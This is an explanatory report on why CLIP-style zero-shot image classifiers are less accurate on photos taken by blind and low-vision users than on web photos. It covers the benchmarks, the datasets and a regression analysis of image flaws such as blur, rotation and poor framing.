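# Why zero-shot image classifiers that score well on standard benchmarks do worse on photos taken by blind users

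## What is zero-shot image classification, and which photos is it tested on?

Image classification is the task of choosing a label from a fixed list to describe what a picture shows. The older way to build a classifier is to train a model on many photos of each category that people have labelled. Such a model can output only the categories in its training set. Zero-shot classification does not need labelled photos of each category. Someone types in the category names, and a model already trained to match pictures with text picks the name that fits best. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, made the method popular, and the name "CLIP" now also covers models that other groups have trained in the same way.

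Researchers usually test these models on web photos, most of which were taken by sighted people. Blind and low-vision people instead take photos to find out what something is, and they cannot check the picture by eye before sending it. Models that do well on web photos are less accurate at naming the objects in blind users' photos.

### How CLIP picks a label

CLIP has two parts, an image encoder and a text encoder. Both are neural networks that output an embedding, a list of several hundred or more numbers that represents the input. OpenAI trained the two encoders together on images from the internet and the text that came with them. Given an image, the model had to predict which of 32,768 randomly chosen snippets of text belonged to it, according to OpenAI's *CLIP*, the article that announced the model. Training pushed the embedding of each image towards that of its own text and away from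 those of the other texts. As a result, a photo of a dog and the words "a photo of a dog" have similar embeddings, even though nobody labelled the photo "dog".

Classifying a new photo then takes four steps:

1. The image encoder turns the photo into an embedding.
2. The user puts each label into a short phrase, such as "a photo of a mug", and the text encoder turns each phrase into an embedding.
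3. The program computes the cosine similarity between the photo's embedding and each phrase's embedding. This is the cosine of the angle between them: 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles.
4. The label with the highest cosine is the answer.

Many programs also report a probability for each label. They get it from the softmax function, which turns any list of scores into positive numbers that add up to one. For label $k$ with cosine $s_k$, the probability is

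$$p_k = \frac{\exp(s_k / T)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j / T)}$$

where $T$, the temperature, is a constant of the model. *Localized Conformal Prediction for Image Classification with Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives 0.01 as its typical value, and dividing by 0.01 is the same as multiplying every cosine by 100.

Suppose someone photographs a mug and offers CLIP three labels:

| Label | Cosine | Cosine × 100 | Probability |
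|---|---|---|---|
| mug | 0.27 | 27 | about 88% |
| bowl | 0.25 | 25 | about 12% |
| vase | 0.21 | 21 | about 0.2% |

Only the differences between the scores matter. "Bowl" is 2 below "mug" after the multiplication, so it gets $e^{-2}$, or 0.135, times the weight of "mug". "Vase" is 6 below and gets $e^{-6}$, or 0.0025, times that weight. The share for "mug" is therefore 1 / (1 + 0.135 + 0.0025), which is 88%. Without the multiplication, the three shares would be roughly 34%, 34% and 32%, because the cosines are so close together. The softmax never changes the order of the labels, so it doesn't affect accuracy, but it does matter to anyone who reads the 88% as the model's confidence.

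That reading can be badly wrong. The three probabilities add up to 100% whatever the photo shows, so the model has to choose a label from the list even if none of them is right. If the list is still mug, bowl and vase, a photo of a Braille display (a device that raises small pins to form Braille letters) will get one of those three labels. The percentages may not show how poorly the labels fit. Cosines of 0.17, 0.15 and 0.11 would mean that every label fits worse than before, but they produce the same 88%, 12% and 0.2%.

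The choice of list can matter as much as the photo. OpenAI gave CLIP pictures of faces along with a list that mixed race categories with words such as "criminal" and "animal". CLIP put about 32.3% of the images of people aged 0 to 20 under one of the offensive words. When OpenAI added "child" to the list, without changing the model or the photos, the share fell to about 8.7%. The wording of the phrases also matters, and OpenAI reported that finding a good one sometimes took trial and error.

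### Where the web photos come from and what the scores mean

A team at Princeton University first published ImageNet in 2009. The team took category names from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, and typed them into image search engines. It then paid crowd workers to keep only the images that showed the object. More than 25,000 workers annotated the full collection of 14 million images in 22,000 categories. In most papers, "ImageNet" means a subset with 1,000 categories, about 1.28 million training images and 50,000 validation images. Researchers usually report their scores on the validation images.

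Each image in this set passed several filters. Someone took it and thought it worth posting, a search engine matched it with the right word, and crowd workers agreed that they could see the object. These filters tend to remove photos in which the object is half out of the frame or too dark to make out. Blind users' photos have not gone through the first filter, which Gurari, Li and colleagues (2018) describe in *VizWiz Grand Challenge* as a judgement that the picture is "worthy to upload to the internet".

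The photos in COCO, a dataset that researchers at Microsoft and several universities released in 2014, come from the photo-sharing site Flickr. The researchers wanted everyday scenes with several objects, so they searched for pairs of objects, such as a dog and a car, and had crowd workers remove pictures that showed one object posed in the middle. Workers then marked which of 80 kinds of object appeared in each image, traced the outline of each one, and wrote captions. COCO photos are therefore messier than ImageNet's, but they are still photos that someone chose to put online.

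The usual ImageNet score is top-1 accuracy, the share of test images for which the model's best guess matches the recorded label. With 1,000 labels, random guessing would get 0.1%. In April 2025, *Perception Encoder* (2025) reported a zero-shot score of 85.4% for the largest version of a CLIP-style model from Meta. A year later, *TIPSv2* (2026) compared eight such models, and 85.4% was still the highest ImageNet score. A large version of the original CLIP scored 75.5%. CoCa, an older Google model that the company never released, had already reached a higher score of 86.3%.

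ImageNet's labels contain a good many mistakes, which affect the scores. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) relabelled the validation images for 625 of the 1,000 categories. The categories they left out were mostly wild animals that only an expert can tell apart. They found that 37.9% of the images showed objects from more than one category and 4.3% showed none of the listed objects. They judged the original label wrong for about 14% of the images. With the new labels, the score of SigLIP 2, a CLIP-style model, rose from 84.1% to 87.1%. GPT-4o, a vision-language model (one that takes an image and text and answers in text), rose from 76.4% to 82.4%. A model trained on ImageNet's own labels did not improve. Part of the rise comes from easier scoring, because any listed object in the photo now counts as a right answer, and any answer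 is accepted when no listed label fits. Even so, a lead of three or four points on ImageNet may be due more to the labels than to the models.

COCO has no standard top-1 score because its makers designed it for other tasks, such as detection, in which a model draws a box around each object and is scored partly on how well the boxes fit. Other researchers used COCO's captions to build a retrieval test, in which the largest Perception Encoder ranks a correct caption first for 75.4% of images. Neither test measures classification accuracy, so their scores aren't comparable to ImageNet scores. Massiceti, Longden and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining CLIP's performance disparities on data from blind/low vision users*, turned COCO into a classification test by using its object annotations as labels. They drew a fixed number of categories at random, took a fixed number of images for each, and had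 CLIP choose among the category names. They did the same with Open Images, another large set of web photos, and with two sets of photos from blind people.

### Why blind people photograph things

Two cans of soup feel the same, as do two bottles of pills or two banknotes of similar size. To tell such objects apart, many blind people take a photo with their phone and have a person or software identify what it shows.

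VizWiz was an early app for this purpose. Its developers presented it in 2010 and released it to the public in May 2011. The user took a photo and recorded a spoken question about it. Replies could come from paid crowd workers, Facebook or Twitter contacts, email, or an automatic image-recognition service. Gurari and colleagues report that 11,045 people used the app to ask 72,205 questions over four years. Some wanted to know whether a makeup foundation contained sunscreen or whether the air conditioner was set to "fan", but many simply asked what an object was, such as ten euros or a butternut squash.

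When the researchers later had new crowd workers answer about 31,000 of the questions, the workers judged roughly 28% of them unanswerable. Some photos were too blurred or dark, and others were clear enough but did not show what the person was asking about, such as the expiry date on a package. The workers were sighted and did not have to choose from a list of labels, so some of the difficulty lies in the photos themselves.

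Human answerers may need to be paid, can take minutes to reply, and see everything in the picture, which may include a credit card or a letter. These drawbacks are a large part of the case for automating the job. By 2018 blind people were already using apps such as TapTapSee, which recognises objects without a human answerer. *VizWiz Grand Challenge Workshop at CVPR 2022*, by Massiceti, Anjum and Gurari, describes both human and automated services. Be My Eyes connected blind people by live video with around 4 million volunteers, while Microsoft's Seeing AI and the company Envision used software to provide descriptions. Blind speakers at the workshop asked for apps that would correct the lighting and framing of a photo. Computer vision researchers discussed models that decline to answer when they would otherwise be wrong, which CLIP's standard procedure cannot do.

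Be My Eyes has since worked with OpenAI to add AI answers to its service. Few users of such apps will ever use CLIP directly, but developers often build its encoders into larger systems that find objects, outline them or write captions, so its weaknesses can still affect them. Massiceti and colleagues give this as their reason for testing CLIP by itself. They regard the result as a worst-case estimate of how well CLIP would work in an assistive app that used it without modification.

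The study used two collections. VizWiz-Classification contains 8,900 photos that people took with the VizWiz app. Annotators labelled them with 200 ImageNet categories and noted flaws such as blur and poor framing. ORBIT contains 3,822 videos in which 67 blind and low-vision people filmed 486 of their own objects with their phones. The Clean videos show each object alone, and the Clutter videos show it among other things.

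### Two meanings of "zero-shot"

Papers use "zero-shot" for two different conditions, and with blind users' photos the difference matters.

Under the stricter condition, the model has had no labelled examples of the categories in the test. CLIP meets this condition in the sense that its training data did not include a set of photos that someone had sorted into mugs, bowls and vases to teach a classifier. The data surely did contain many photos of mugs, though, some with the word "mug" in the caption.

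The looser condition requires only that the model has not trained on the dataset the test images come from. OpenAI was using this condition when it reported that CLIP matched ResNet-50, a standard classifier from 2015, on ImageNet without training on any of the 1.28 million images used to train ResNet-50.

Testing ResNet-50 on VizWiz-Classification is zero-shot in the looser sense, because the model was never trained on photos from that set. But the 200 categories come from ImageNet, and ResNet-50 was trained on about 1,280 labelled photos of each. CLIP was trained on none of those labelled photos, so the same score from both models would reflect quite different training.

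Some models are hard to classify as zero-shot or not. *Perception Encoder* lists several high-scoring proprietary models, including CoCa, and says that JFT-3B, the internal Google dataset used to train them, is "likely tuned for ImageNet". If so, their ImageNet scores are zero-shot in a weaker sense than CLIP's, even though they weren't trained on ImageNet itself.

Training on a benchmark's labelled photos can raise a model's score on that benchmark without helping it on other kinds of photos. *Robust Fine-tuning of Zero-shot Models via Variance Reduction* (Zhu, Cui and Zhang, 2024) reports scores for a small version of CLIP, both used zero-shot and with a simple classifier on top that was trained on ImageNet's labels. On ImageNet's test photos, which resemble the training photos, the zero-shot version scored 63.3% and the trained one 75.4%. On ObjectNet, a set of photos that show everyday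 objects at odd angles and against unusual backgrounds, the zero-shot version scored 43.5% and the trained one 41.5%.

### Distribution shift and percentage points

The drop from ImageNet to ObjectNet shows how a distribution shift can affect a model's performance. A distribution shift is a difference between the images a model was trained or tested on and the images it is used on. Blind users' photos can differ from web photos in appearance, for instance because of blur or bad light, and in content, since a blind person may own and photograph things that rarely appear online.

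A shift doesn't always lower a model's score, even if it lowered the scores of earlier models. The largest Perception Encoder gets 88.2% on the usual version of ObjectNet, compared with 85.4% on ImageNet. This comparison somewhat overstates how well the model handles the shift, because that version of ObjectNet has only 113 categories, all of which also occur in ImageNet. On the full set of 313 categories, the same model gets 79.0%. Accuracy depends on which categories a test includes and how many there are, so two scores are comparable only if the tests match in both.

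A shift also affects some models more than others. In *Xray-Visual Models*, Mishra, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared a mid-sized Perception Encoder with a model they had trained on Facebook and Instagram posts. The Perception Encoder was better at finding the right caption for a COCO image (75.9% to 73.2%), but their own model was better on image and text pairs from Facebook's search data (52.1% to 49.4%). Someone who relied on the COCO score would have picked the worse model for use on Facebook.

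This report gives differences in accuracy in percentage points, calculated by subtracting one percentage from another. For example, the small CLIP model above went from 63.3% on ImageNet to 43.5% on ObjectNet, a fall of 19.8 percentage points, which is 31% of its ImageNet accuracy. The accuracy gap for blind users is accuracy on web photos minus accuracy on blind users' photos. Massiceti and colleagues found an average gap of 15 percentage points across 25 versions of CLIP.

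## How much accuracy does CLIP lose on blind users' photos?

Massiceti and colleagues found that CLIP chose the right label for 66.5% of web photos and 51.5% of blind users' photos, a gap of 15 percentage points. It mislabeled roughly one in three web photos and one in two of the blind users' photos, which is about 45% more errors. The web photos came from COCO and Open Images, and the blind users' photos came from ORBIT and VizWiz-Classification. The researchers tested 25 versions of CLIP on 80,000 to 100,000 images from each dataset and averaged the results.

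The published numbers cover only these two averages. A chart has a bar for each of the four datasets, but the bars aren't labeled with values, so the exact accuracy on ORBIT or VizWiz-Classification alone is unknown.

### How the test puts four datasets on one scale

COCO has 80 categories, VizWiz-Classification has 200 and Open Images has about 20,600. If CLIP had to choose among all of a dataset's labels, its scores would mostly reflect how many labels there were. Random guessing would be right once in 80 tries on COCO and about once in 20,600 on Open Images.

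Longer lists of labels are also harder for a model that isn't guessing. If a photo of a mug has a cosine of 0.27 with "mug" and 0.25 with "bowl", CLIP classifies it correctly. If "teacup" is then added to the list and has a cosine of 0.28, CLIP gets the photo wrong. Adding a wrong label can turn a right answer into a wrong one but never the reverse, because it doesn't change the other cosines.

Massiceti and colleagues therefore gave CLIP lists of the same length for every dataset. They took the procedure from meta-learning, a field in which researchers train models on many small tasks, called episodes. It works like this:

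1. Draw N categories at random from the dataset.
2. Draw M images of each category.
3. Have CLIP choose among the N category names for each of the N × M images.
4. Repeat the first three steps T times and compute the share of right answers over all the images.

As a formula, the accuracy on one dataset is

$$A = \frac{1}{TNM}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{c \in C_t}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}\big[\hat{y}_t(x_{t,c,m}) = c\big]$$

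where $C_t$ is the set of N categories in task $t$, $x_{t,c,m}$ is the $m$-th image drawn for category $c$, and $\hat{y}_t$ is the label that CLIP picks from $C_t$. The bracket counts 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

The paper does not give the values of N, M and T for this comparison, but they were the same for all four datasets and were probably 20, 100 and 50. Massiceti and colleagues used those values in another experiment, which they describe as following the standard set-up, and 20 × 100 × 50 gives 100,000 images, the top of the range they report. With 20 labels, random guessing would score 5% on every dataset.

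Drawing the same number of images per category also gives each category equal weight whenever it is drawn. In an ordinary average, people would dominate because they appear in far more COCO photos than toasters do.

The image count includes many repeats. The COCO photos came from a set of only 5,000, so CLIP saw each one at least 16 times on average. VizWiz-Classification has 8,900 photos, so CLIP saw each of those at least nine times on average. A repeated photo comes with a different list of labels, which makes it a new problem for the model, but it adds little evidence about how CLIP would do on photos outside the set. Confidence intervals that treat every draw as a separate photo will therefore be too narrow.

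The accuracy a blind person would get from an app would also differ from 51.5% because of how the test is set up. The test weights all categories equally, but blind users photograph some things far more often than others. It also gives CLIP only 20 names to choose from, one of which is right. An app would need a list of hundreds or thousands, which would lower CLIP's accuracy on the same photos. In this respect the test is easier than real use, although the researchers regard its result as a worst-case estimate.

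### Which versions of CLIP have smaller gaps

The 15-point gap is an average, and the gaps for individual models ranged from 6.7 to 22.8 points. ViT-g/14, trained on LAION-2B, an open collection of about two billion captioned images, had the smallest gap. ViT-B/32, trained on the 14 million image-caption pairs in DataComp-M, had the largest.

"ViT" stands for vision transformer, a type of neural network that cuts an image into square patches and processes them together. The letter gives the network's size, from B (base) through L (large) and H (huge) to g (giant). A B model has about 150 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the g model has 1.4 billion. The number after the slash is the width of a patch in pixels.

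Massiceti and colleagues chart the gap for all 25 versions, from the largest (1) to the smallest (25). The table below gives the positions of the 14 versions for which the same training data was used with encoders of several sizes. WIT is the private dataset that OpenAI used to train the original CLIP.

| Training data | B/32 | B/16 | L/14 | H/14 | g/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION, 80 million pairs | 9 | 14 | 16 | | |
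| LAION, 400 million pairs | 6 | 18 | 19 | | |
| WIT, 400 million pairs | 5 | 11 | 20 | | |
| LAION, 2 billion pairs | 15 | 17 | 23 | 24 | 25 |

The gap shrinks from left to right in every row. The bottom row is the best evidence that the encoder itself makes the difference, because all five models there processed 32 to 34 billion examples during training, according to their file names. Size is probably not the only factor. B/32 and B/16 have almost the same number of parameters, but B/16 has the smaller gap in all four rows. B/16 divides a photo into four times as many patches, and the finer detail may help when an object is small or partly out of the frame.

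The effect of training data is less clear. The top and bottom rows can be compared fairly cleanly because their models also processed similar numbers of examples. The models in the top row were trained on each of their 80 million pairs about 400 times, while those in the bottom row repeated their two billion pairs far less often. At all three model sizes that the rows share, the models trained on two billion pairs had the smaller gap, so a wider variety of images and captions does seem to help.

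A larger dataset does not guarantee a smaller gap, however. A B/16 model trained on CommonPool-L, a mostly unfiltered collection of 1.28 billion image-text pairs from the web, had the third-largest gap. The same encoder trained on 80 million LAION pairs came 14th. The CommonPool model processed only about a billion examples in training, while the LAION model processed 34 billion, so the cause could be the shorter training, the quality of the pairs, or both. The model with the most training data, an L/14 with 3.8 billion pairs, came 21st, behind an L/14 trained on two billion.

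A small gap isn't always a good sign, since a model that guessed at random would have no gap. Three B/32 models trained on between 1.4 and 12.8 million pairs ranked 8th, 10th and 12th, with smaller gaps than models trained on ten times as many. Most likely they were poor at recognising web photos too.

As models become more accurate, the gap in percentage points can shrink while the relative disadvantage grows. Suppose one model gets 60% of web photos and 40% of blind users' photos right, and a better one gets 90% and 83%. The gap falls from 20 points to 7, but the first model's error rate is 1.5 times as high on blind users' photos as on web photos, and the second's is 1.7 times as high. The chart gives only the differences for each version of CLIP, not the accuracies, so we can't tell from it whether this happened with the large models.

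All 25 versions of CLIP were less accurate on blind users' photos. The average gap was 15 points, but 17 of the versions have B encoders, which raises the average. An app built on the ViT-g/14 model would start with less than half that gap, but it would have to run a network about nine times as large as one with a B encoder.

### Harder photos or harder labels?

The comparison doesn't show that blur, bad framing and poor light account for all of the 15-point difference, because the four datasets also contain different objects with different names. The labels in one dataset can be harder to tell apart than those in another, even when both have the same number of labels.

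CLIP's accuracy can differ by much more than 15 points between datasets that have nothing to do with blind users. In *MYOPIA* (2026), a B/32 version of CLIP scored 89.0% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos of animals and vehicles, and 21.6% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Both datasets have ten labels. Replacing each class name with a one-sentence description raised accuracy on MNIST to 32.7% but lowered it on COCO from 69.6% to 66.7%.

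ORBIT's labels are a particular problem. The blind and low-vision people who filmed the objects also chose their names, and Massiceti and colleagues gave CLIP those names unedited. Some are misspelt ("apple wath", "my braille displat", "white mobility came"). Others, such as "cup again", "clickr" and "skip prep", would puzzle someone who wasn't there. A web dataset would label such objects simply "watch" or "cup".

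Many of the names also overlap. ORBIT has 349 distinct labels, and about 20 of them are for headphones or earphones, including "airpods", "my airpods", "apple airpods" and "single airpod". If CLIP chooses from 20 labels drawn at random from the full list, the options for a photo of one of these objects will include at least one other headphone name about two times in three. CLIP might then recognise the object and still be marked wrong for answering "airpods" instead of "my airpods".

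Others have cleaned up ORBIT's object names before using the dataset. To build a test for vision-language models, *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users* (2025) grouped similar objects and used a language model to name each group. "Wrist watch", "my apple watch" and "risk watch" all became "watch".

The overlapping names are unlikely to explain the whole gap. In another experiment, Massiceti and colleagues also used ORBIT and lists of 20 labels, but they drew the wrong labels from different groups of similar objects, so that near-duplicates would seldom appear in the same list. CLIP recognised everyday objects 58.9% of the time when the video showed the object alone and 50.9% of the time when other things were in view. Both figures are below the 66.5% for web photos, even though they exclude assistive objects such as white canes. The remaining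 difference can't all be attributed to the photos, because the labels still had their odd spellings and the objects still weren't the same ones as in COCO or Open Images.

Another bias may make the gap look smaller than it is. COCO photos often show several objects. If a photo chosen as an example of "dog" also shows a car, and "car" is on the list, CLIP can correctly answer "car" and be marked wrong. These errors would lower CLIP's score on web photos, and the paper doesn't mention accounting for them.

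In this comparison, CLIP does worse on the two collections of photos taken by blind people than on the two collections of web photos, but the labels differed between the two kinds of photo. To find out how much of the loss is due to the photos, researchers would have to use the same labels for both.

### Newer contrastive models

All 25 models date from 2021 to 2023. Newer CLIP-style models include SigLIP 2, Perception Encoder and MetaCLIP 2, but nobody seems to have published a repeat of the four-dataset comparison with any of them.

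The newer models might have a smaller gap because they score far higher than the original CLIP on ImageNet and learned from more data. *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs* (2025) reports 85.0% on ImageNet for the largest SigLIP 2. *GoldiCLIP* (2026) puts the training sets of SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder at 5 to 10 billion images, compared with 3.8 billion pairs for the largest set among the 25. If the pattern in the table continued, the gap for such models would be 6.7 points or less.

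It might not continue, because extra data helps much more with some kinds of image than with others. *GoldiCLIP* compares two versions of the first SigLIP, one trained on 30 million images and the other on 10 billion, across ten standard datasets. Average accuracy rose from 49.6% to 78.1% with the larger training set. The gain was 68.8 points on one dataset but only 1.3 on another, where the version trained on less data was already right 91% of the time. It is hard to guess from these results whether blind users' photos would gain more or less than web photos. A newer model could improve on both without changing the gap.

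The closest thing to newer evidence comes from a yearly competition on VizWiz-Classification. *Propose, Match, then Vote* (Zuo, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes an entry that finished in the top three. It started with VOLO, a conventional classifier trained on ImageNet, which got 57.1% of the photos right by itself. VOLO's 20 best guesses for each photo then went to two other models. LLaVA, a vision-language model, chose a label based on the photo, and Kimi, a language model, chose one based on a third model's description of it. If the two labels matched, the system used that label. Otherwise, several image classifiers voted. The full system got 67.7% right.

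Zuo and colleagues' system scored 67.7%, 10.5 points higher than VOLO, so the photos contained much of the information needed to name the objects. This result doesn't give a new figure for the gap between web photos and blind users' photos, because they did not run the system on web photos. The gain also came from combining several kinds of model, and they did not test a newer contrastive model by itself. Their 67.7% is not comparable to the 51.5% for CLIP, which is an average over two datasets and 25 models on short random lists. Even on the photos without quality flaws, a slightly simpler version of the system was right only 68.8% of the time.

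## Which flaws in the photos cause errors?

Researchers have recorded six flaws in blind users' photos: poor framing, blur, rotation, obstruction, too much light and too little. Comparing sharp and blurred photos within a single dataset tests the effect of blur better than comparing ORBIT with COCO, because those two datasets also have different labels.

### How common the flaws are

In *Assessing Image Quality Issues for Real-World Problems* (2020), Chiu, Zhao and Gurari had crowd workers examine 39,181 photos that blind people took with the VizWiz app, with five workers per photo. Each worker either described the photo in a sentence or declared it too poor to recognise, then ticked any flaws. A label counted if at least two workers chose it.

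| Label | Share of all photos | Unrecognisable share of the photos with that label |
|---|---|---|
| Poor framing | 55.6% | 18.9% |
| Blur | 41.0% | 25.5% |
| Rotation | 17.5% | 8.3% |
| Too dark | 5.6% | 47.3% |
| Too bright | 5.3% | 40.5% |
| Obstruction | 3.6% | 47.5% |
| No flaws | 48.4% | 3.9% |
| All photos | 100% | 14.8% |

A photo can have several flaws. A label applies if at least two workers choose it, so a photo counts as both flawed and flawless if two workers tick "framing" and two others tick "no issues". That is why poor framing affects 55.6% of the photos although 48.4% are labeled as having no flaws. Chiu and colleagues put the share of flawed photos at about half, but by their two-worker rule it is at least 55.6%.

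Obstruction and bad light are rare but often make a photo unrecognisable to a sighted viewer. Blur and poor framing have this effect less often, but they are so common that each appears in about 71% of the unrecognisable photos. Rotated photos were easier to recognise than average, probably because the workers who viewed them could turn the image on their screens.

To measure how flaws go together, the researchers used an index that compares how common flaw B is with and without flaw A:

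$$I(A,B) = \frac{P(B \mid A) - P(B \mid \text{not } A)}{P(B)}$$

About 48% of badly framed photos are blurred, compared with 33% of other photos. This difference of about 15 percentage points is 0.37 times the overall blur rate of 41.0%. About a quarter of all photos are both badly framed and blurred. Obstruction is also more common in photos that are too bright, at roughly 9% compared with 3% in other photos. Blur and rotation are unrelated.

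The index can't show whether flaw A makes flaw B happen more often, although Chiu and colleagues read a high value as a sign that it does. The index is higher from framing to blur (0.37) than from blur to framing (0.28) only because one flaw is more common than the other.

### How the flaws arise and what they remove

The usual preparation for CLIP shrinks a photo until its shorter side is 224 pixels, then keeps only the central square. This makes some flaws worse and hides others.

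Blind photographers can frame a photo poorly because they have to judge its edges from the positions of the phone and the object. Holding the phone too close cuts off part of the object's outline, so a mug without its handle may look like a bowl. Holding it too far away leaves the object only a few pixels wide once the photo is shrunk. An object off to one side may be cropped out entirely, because CLIP's preprocessing cuts the photo to a square, which removes an eighth of the length of a standard 4:3 phone photo at each end.

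The camera can also miss the object completely. *Exploring Object Status Recognition for Recipe Progress Tracking in Non-Visual Cooking* (2025) describes blind cooks who wore cameras on their chests. In one video, the camera missed the cutting board while the cook prepared the ingredients, and the system's predictions were only 40% accurate even though the light was good.

Blur usually comes from a phone that moves during the exposure or a lens that focuses at the wrong distance. A sighted person notices the blur on the screen and retakes the photo. Blur removes fine detail first. If it spreads each point over ten pixels, it erases lettering with strokes thinner than that but hardly changes the outline of a can 800 pixels wide. Mild blur may not affect CLIP at all, because photos are shrunk before the model processes them. Shrinking a photo 2,240 pixels wide tenfold reduces a ten-pixel smear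 to about one pixel, and it erases small print even if the photo is sharp.

Many objects feel much the same either way up, so someone who can't see the label may photograph a can upside down or a box on its side. Rotation removes nothing from the picture, but it puts the parts in unfamiliar places. A vision transformer uses each patch's position as well as its content, and the web photos it learned from mostly show bottles upright and text running left to right.

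Obstruction is often a finger over the lens, which a blind photographer may not notice. The finger hides part of the object, and CLIP encodes the whole image, including the finger, in a single embedding.

Someone who cannot perceive light may not know that the lamp is off or that a bright window is behind the object. In a dark photo, the pixel values are all close to black, so the object differs little from its background, and random sensor noise can be as large as that difference. In an overexposed area, the pixels all reach the maximum value, so printed text there disappears and darkening the photo afterwards can't recover it.

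### How the CLIP study separated the flaws

Because blurred photos are also more likely to have poor framing, a simple comparison of blurred and sharp photos would mix the two effects. Massiceti and colleagues used logistic regression to separate them. This method estimates how the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, here a right or wrong answer, depends on several factors at once:

$$p_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z_i}}, \qquad z_i = a + c\,d_i + \sum_k (b_k + g_k\,d_i)\,x_{ik}$$

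Here $p_i$ is the probability that CLIP picks the right label for image $i$, and $a$ is the intercept. $x_{ik}$ is 1 if the image has flaw $k$ and 0 otherwise, and $b_k$ is the coefficient for that flaw. $d_i$ is 1 if the image shows an assistive object that only blind people use, such as a white cane, and 0 otherwise. The coefficient $c$ measures how much harder these objects are to classify in general, and $g_k$ measures whether flaw $k$ reduces accuracy more or less for them than for other objects. The researchers also include an error term for other factors. They dropped the terms with $d_i$ for VizWiz-Classification because it has no labels for assistive objects.

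The coefficients are hard to read directly because they apply to $z$, which is not a probability. The researchers therefore converted them into marginal effects. For a flaw with coefficient $b$ and an everyday object, the marginal effect on one image is

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial x} = b\, p\,(1-p)$$

A coefficient of −0.5 means a loss of 12.5 percentage points on a photo that CLIP has a 50% chance of getting right, and 4.5 points on one where its chance is 90%. The published figure for each flaw is the average effect over all the images. A marginal effect of −0.11 means that CLIP is on average 11 points less likely to be right when the flaw is present and the other recorded factors stay the same.

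The researchers ran the regression separately for each of the 25 versions of CLIP, on 93,698 frames from ORBIT Clean and 6,764 photos from VizWiz-Classification. They counted each image once, even if their sampling had drawn it several times.

The ORBIT sample contains less information than its size suggests. Many frames come from the same video and show the same object in the same room, so one dim video could supply hundreds of dark frames. The regression assumes that errors are independent across frames. Nearly all the effects of single flaws in ORBIT are significant at the 99% level, but that level would be harder to reach if the analysis accounted for the repetition.

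### What each flaw costs CLIP

The table shows how common each flaw is in the two datasets and its average marginal effect across the 25 versions, in percentage points.

| Flaw | ORBIT Clean: share of frames | ORBIT Clean: effect | VizWiz-Classification: share of photos | VizWiz-Classification: effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 33% | −11 | 38% | −1 |
| Rotation | 16% | −9 | 17% | −8 |
| Obstruction | 13% | −9 | 2% | −14 |
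| Poor light | 4% | −23 | 9% | −8 |
| Poor framing | 59% | +4 | 55% | −1 |

Only rotation has nearly the same effect in both. It is also the flaw that bothers people least, since they can turn the photo or tilt their heads. Training on more data doesn't remove the problem. Rotation still lowered scores by 3 to 12 points among the versions trained on LAION's two billion pairs, depending on the model and dataset.

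Results on the two datasets differ most clearly for blur. One likely reason is how the photos were labelled. In ORBIT, the person who filmed the object also named it, so even a frame too blurred to recognise has a label. VizWiz-Classification's annotators had only the photo and couldn't name an object they couldn't make out, so the most blurred photos are probably missing from that dataset. ORBIT's overlapping labels may matter too, because a blurred photo can show enough to tell a bottle from a keyboard but not "apple earpods" from "bose earpods". The researchers tested neither explanation.

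The 14-point figure for obstruction in VizWiz-Classification comes from only 142 photos. A percentage measured on so few photos has a 95% margin of error of about 8 points either way, so the true figure may be no different from ORBIT's 9 points. ORBIT's annotators marked obstruction six times as often, perhaps because they counted milder cases.

The effect of poor light in VizWiz-Classification is smaller than 8 points. The researchers estimated the effects of too much and too little light separately, and found average losses of about 3 points for too much and 5 points for too little. The 8 appears to be the sum of these, but few photos have both flaws. Neither effect was significant at the 95% level for most of the models. The 23-point loss in ORBIT could be due to much darker or brighter pictures, or the few videos with poor light could show objects that are harder for CLIP to classify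 even in good light. The regression controls for whether an object is assistive but not for which object it is.

### Why poor framing seems to help in ORBIT

In ORBIT, CLIP was about 4 percentage points more likely to be right when the object was poorly framed. The effect was positive for 22 of the 25 versions of CLIP. Taken literally, this would mean that cutting off part of an object makes it easier to recognise.

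Massiceti and colleagues explain the apparent benefit of poor framing by the way people filmed. Participants were told to start with the phone close to the object, so that they knew where it was, and then to move the phone away. Early frames therefore tend to cut off the object's edges but show it large and in detail, while later frames fit the whole object in but show it smaller. The regression had no variable for distance, so the benefit of being close appeared as a benefit of poor framing.

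VizWiz photos didn't follow this routine, and their average effect was a loss of about 1 point, significant at the 95% level for 7 of the 25 models. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers don't report testing it directly. They could have done so by adding the time since the start of the video, or the size of the object in the frame, to the regression. If the explanation is right, the effect of framing should fall to zero or below once distance is held constant.

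The 1-point loss may understate the effect of poor framing. Workers labeled a VizWiz photo as poorly framed if part of something necessary was missing, and they had to guess what was necessary. The label covers both a cereal box with one corner cut off and a photo that shows only a strip of the box. If most cases are mild, the average loss will be close to zero even if the classifier fails on the severe ones.

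### How much the flaws cost together

Massiceti and colleagues say the effects add up when a photo has several flaws, but their regression assumes this (strictly, it adds the effects in $z$) because it has no terms for combinations of flaws. Garg, Morgan and colleagues (2025), in *It's trained by non-disabled people*, included such terms when they tested vision-language models on product photos, and found that two flaws together did less damage than the sum of their separate effects. If a photo is already too blurred to read, turning it sideways does little more harm. Similarly, Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, found that several distribution shifts of other kinds were usually worse together than one alone, but the hardest shift tended to dominate.

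Multiplying each flaw's effect by the share of images that have it, then adding the results, gives a rough total. The total is about 3 percentage points for VizWiz-Classification, nearly half of it from rotation, and about 7 points for ORBIT Clean, excluding framing, half of it from blur. By this estimate, the recorded flaws account for less than half of the 15-point gap between blind users' photos and web photos. Some web photos have flaws too, which would make that share smaller.

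That estimate could be too low because a yes-or-no label doesn't separate slight blur from severe blur, and distance isn't labelled. It also applies only to photos that were included in the datasets. In everyday use, CLIP would also fail on many of the 14.8% of photos that sighted workers couldn't recognise, and these are the photos where a better picture would help most.

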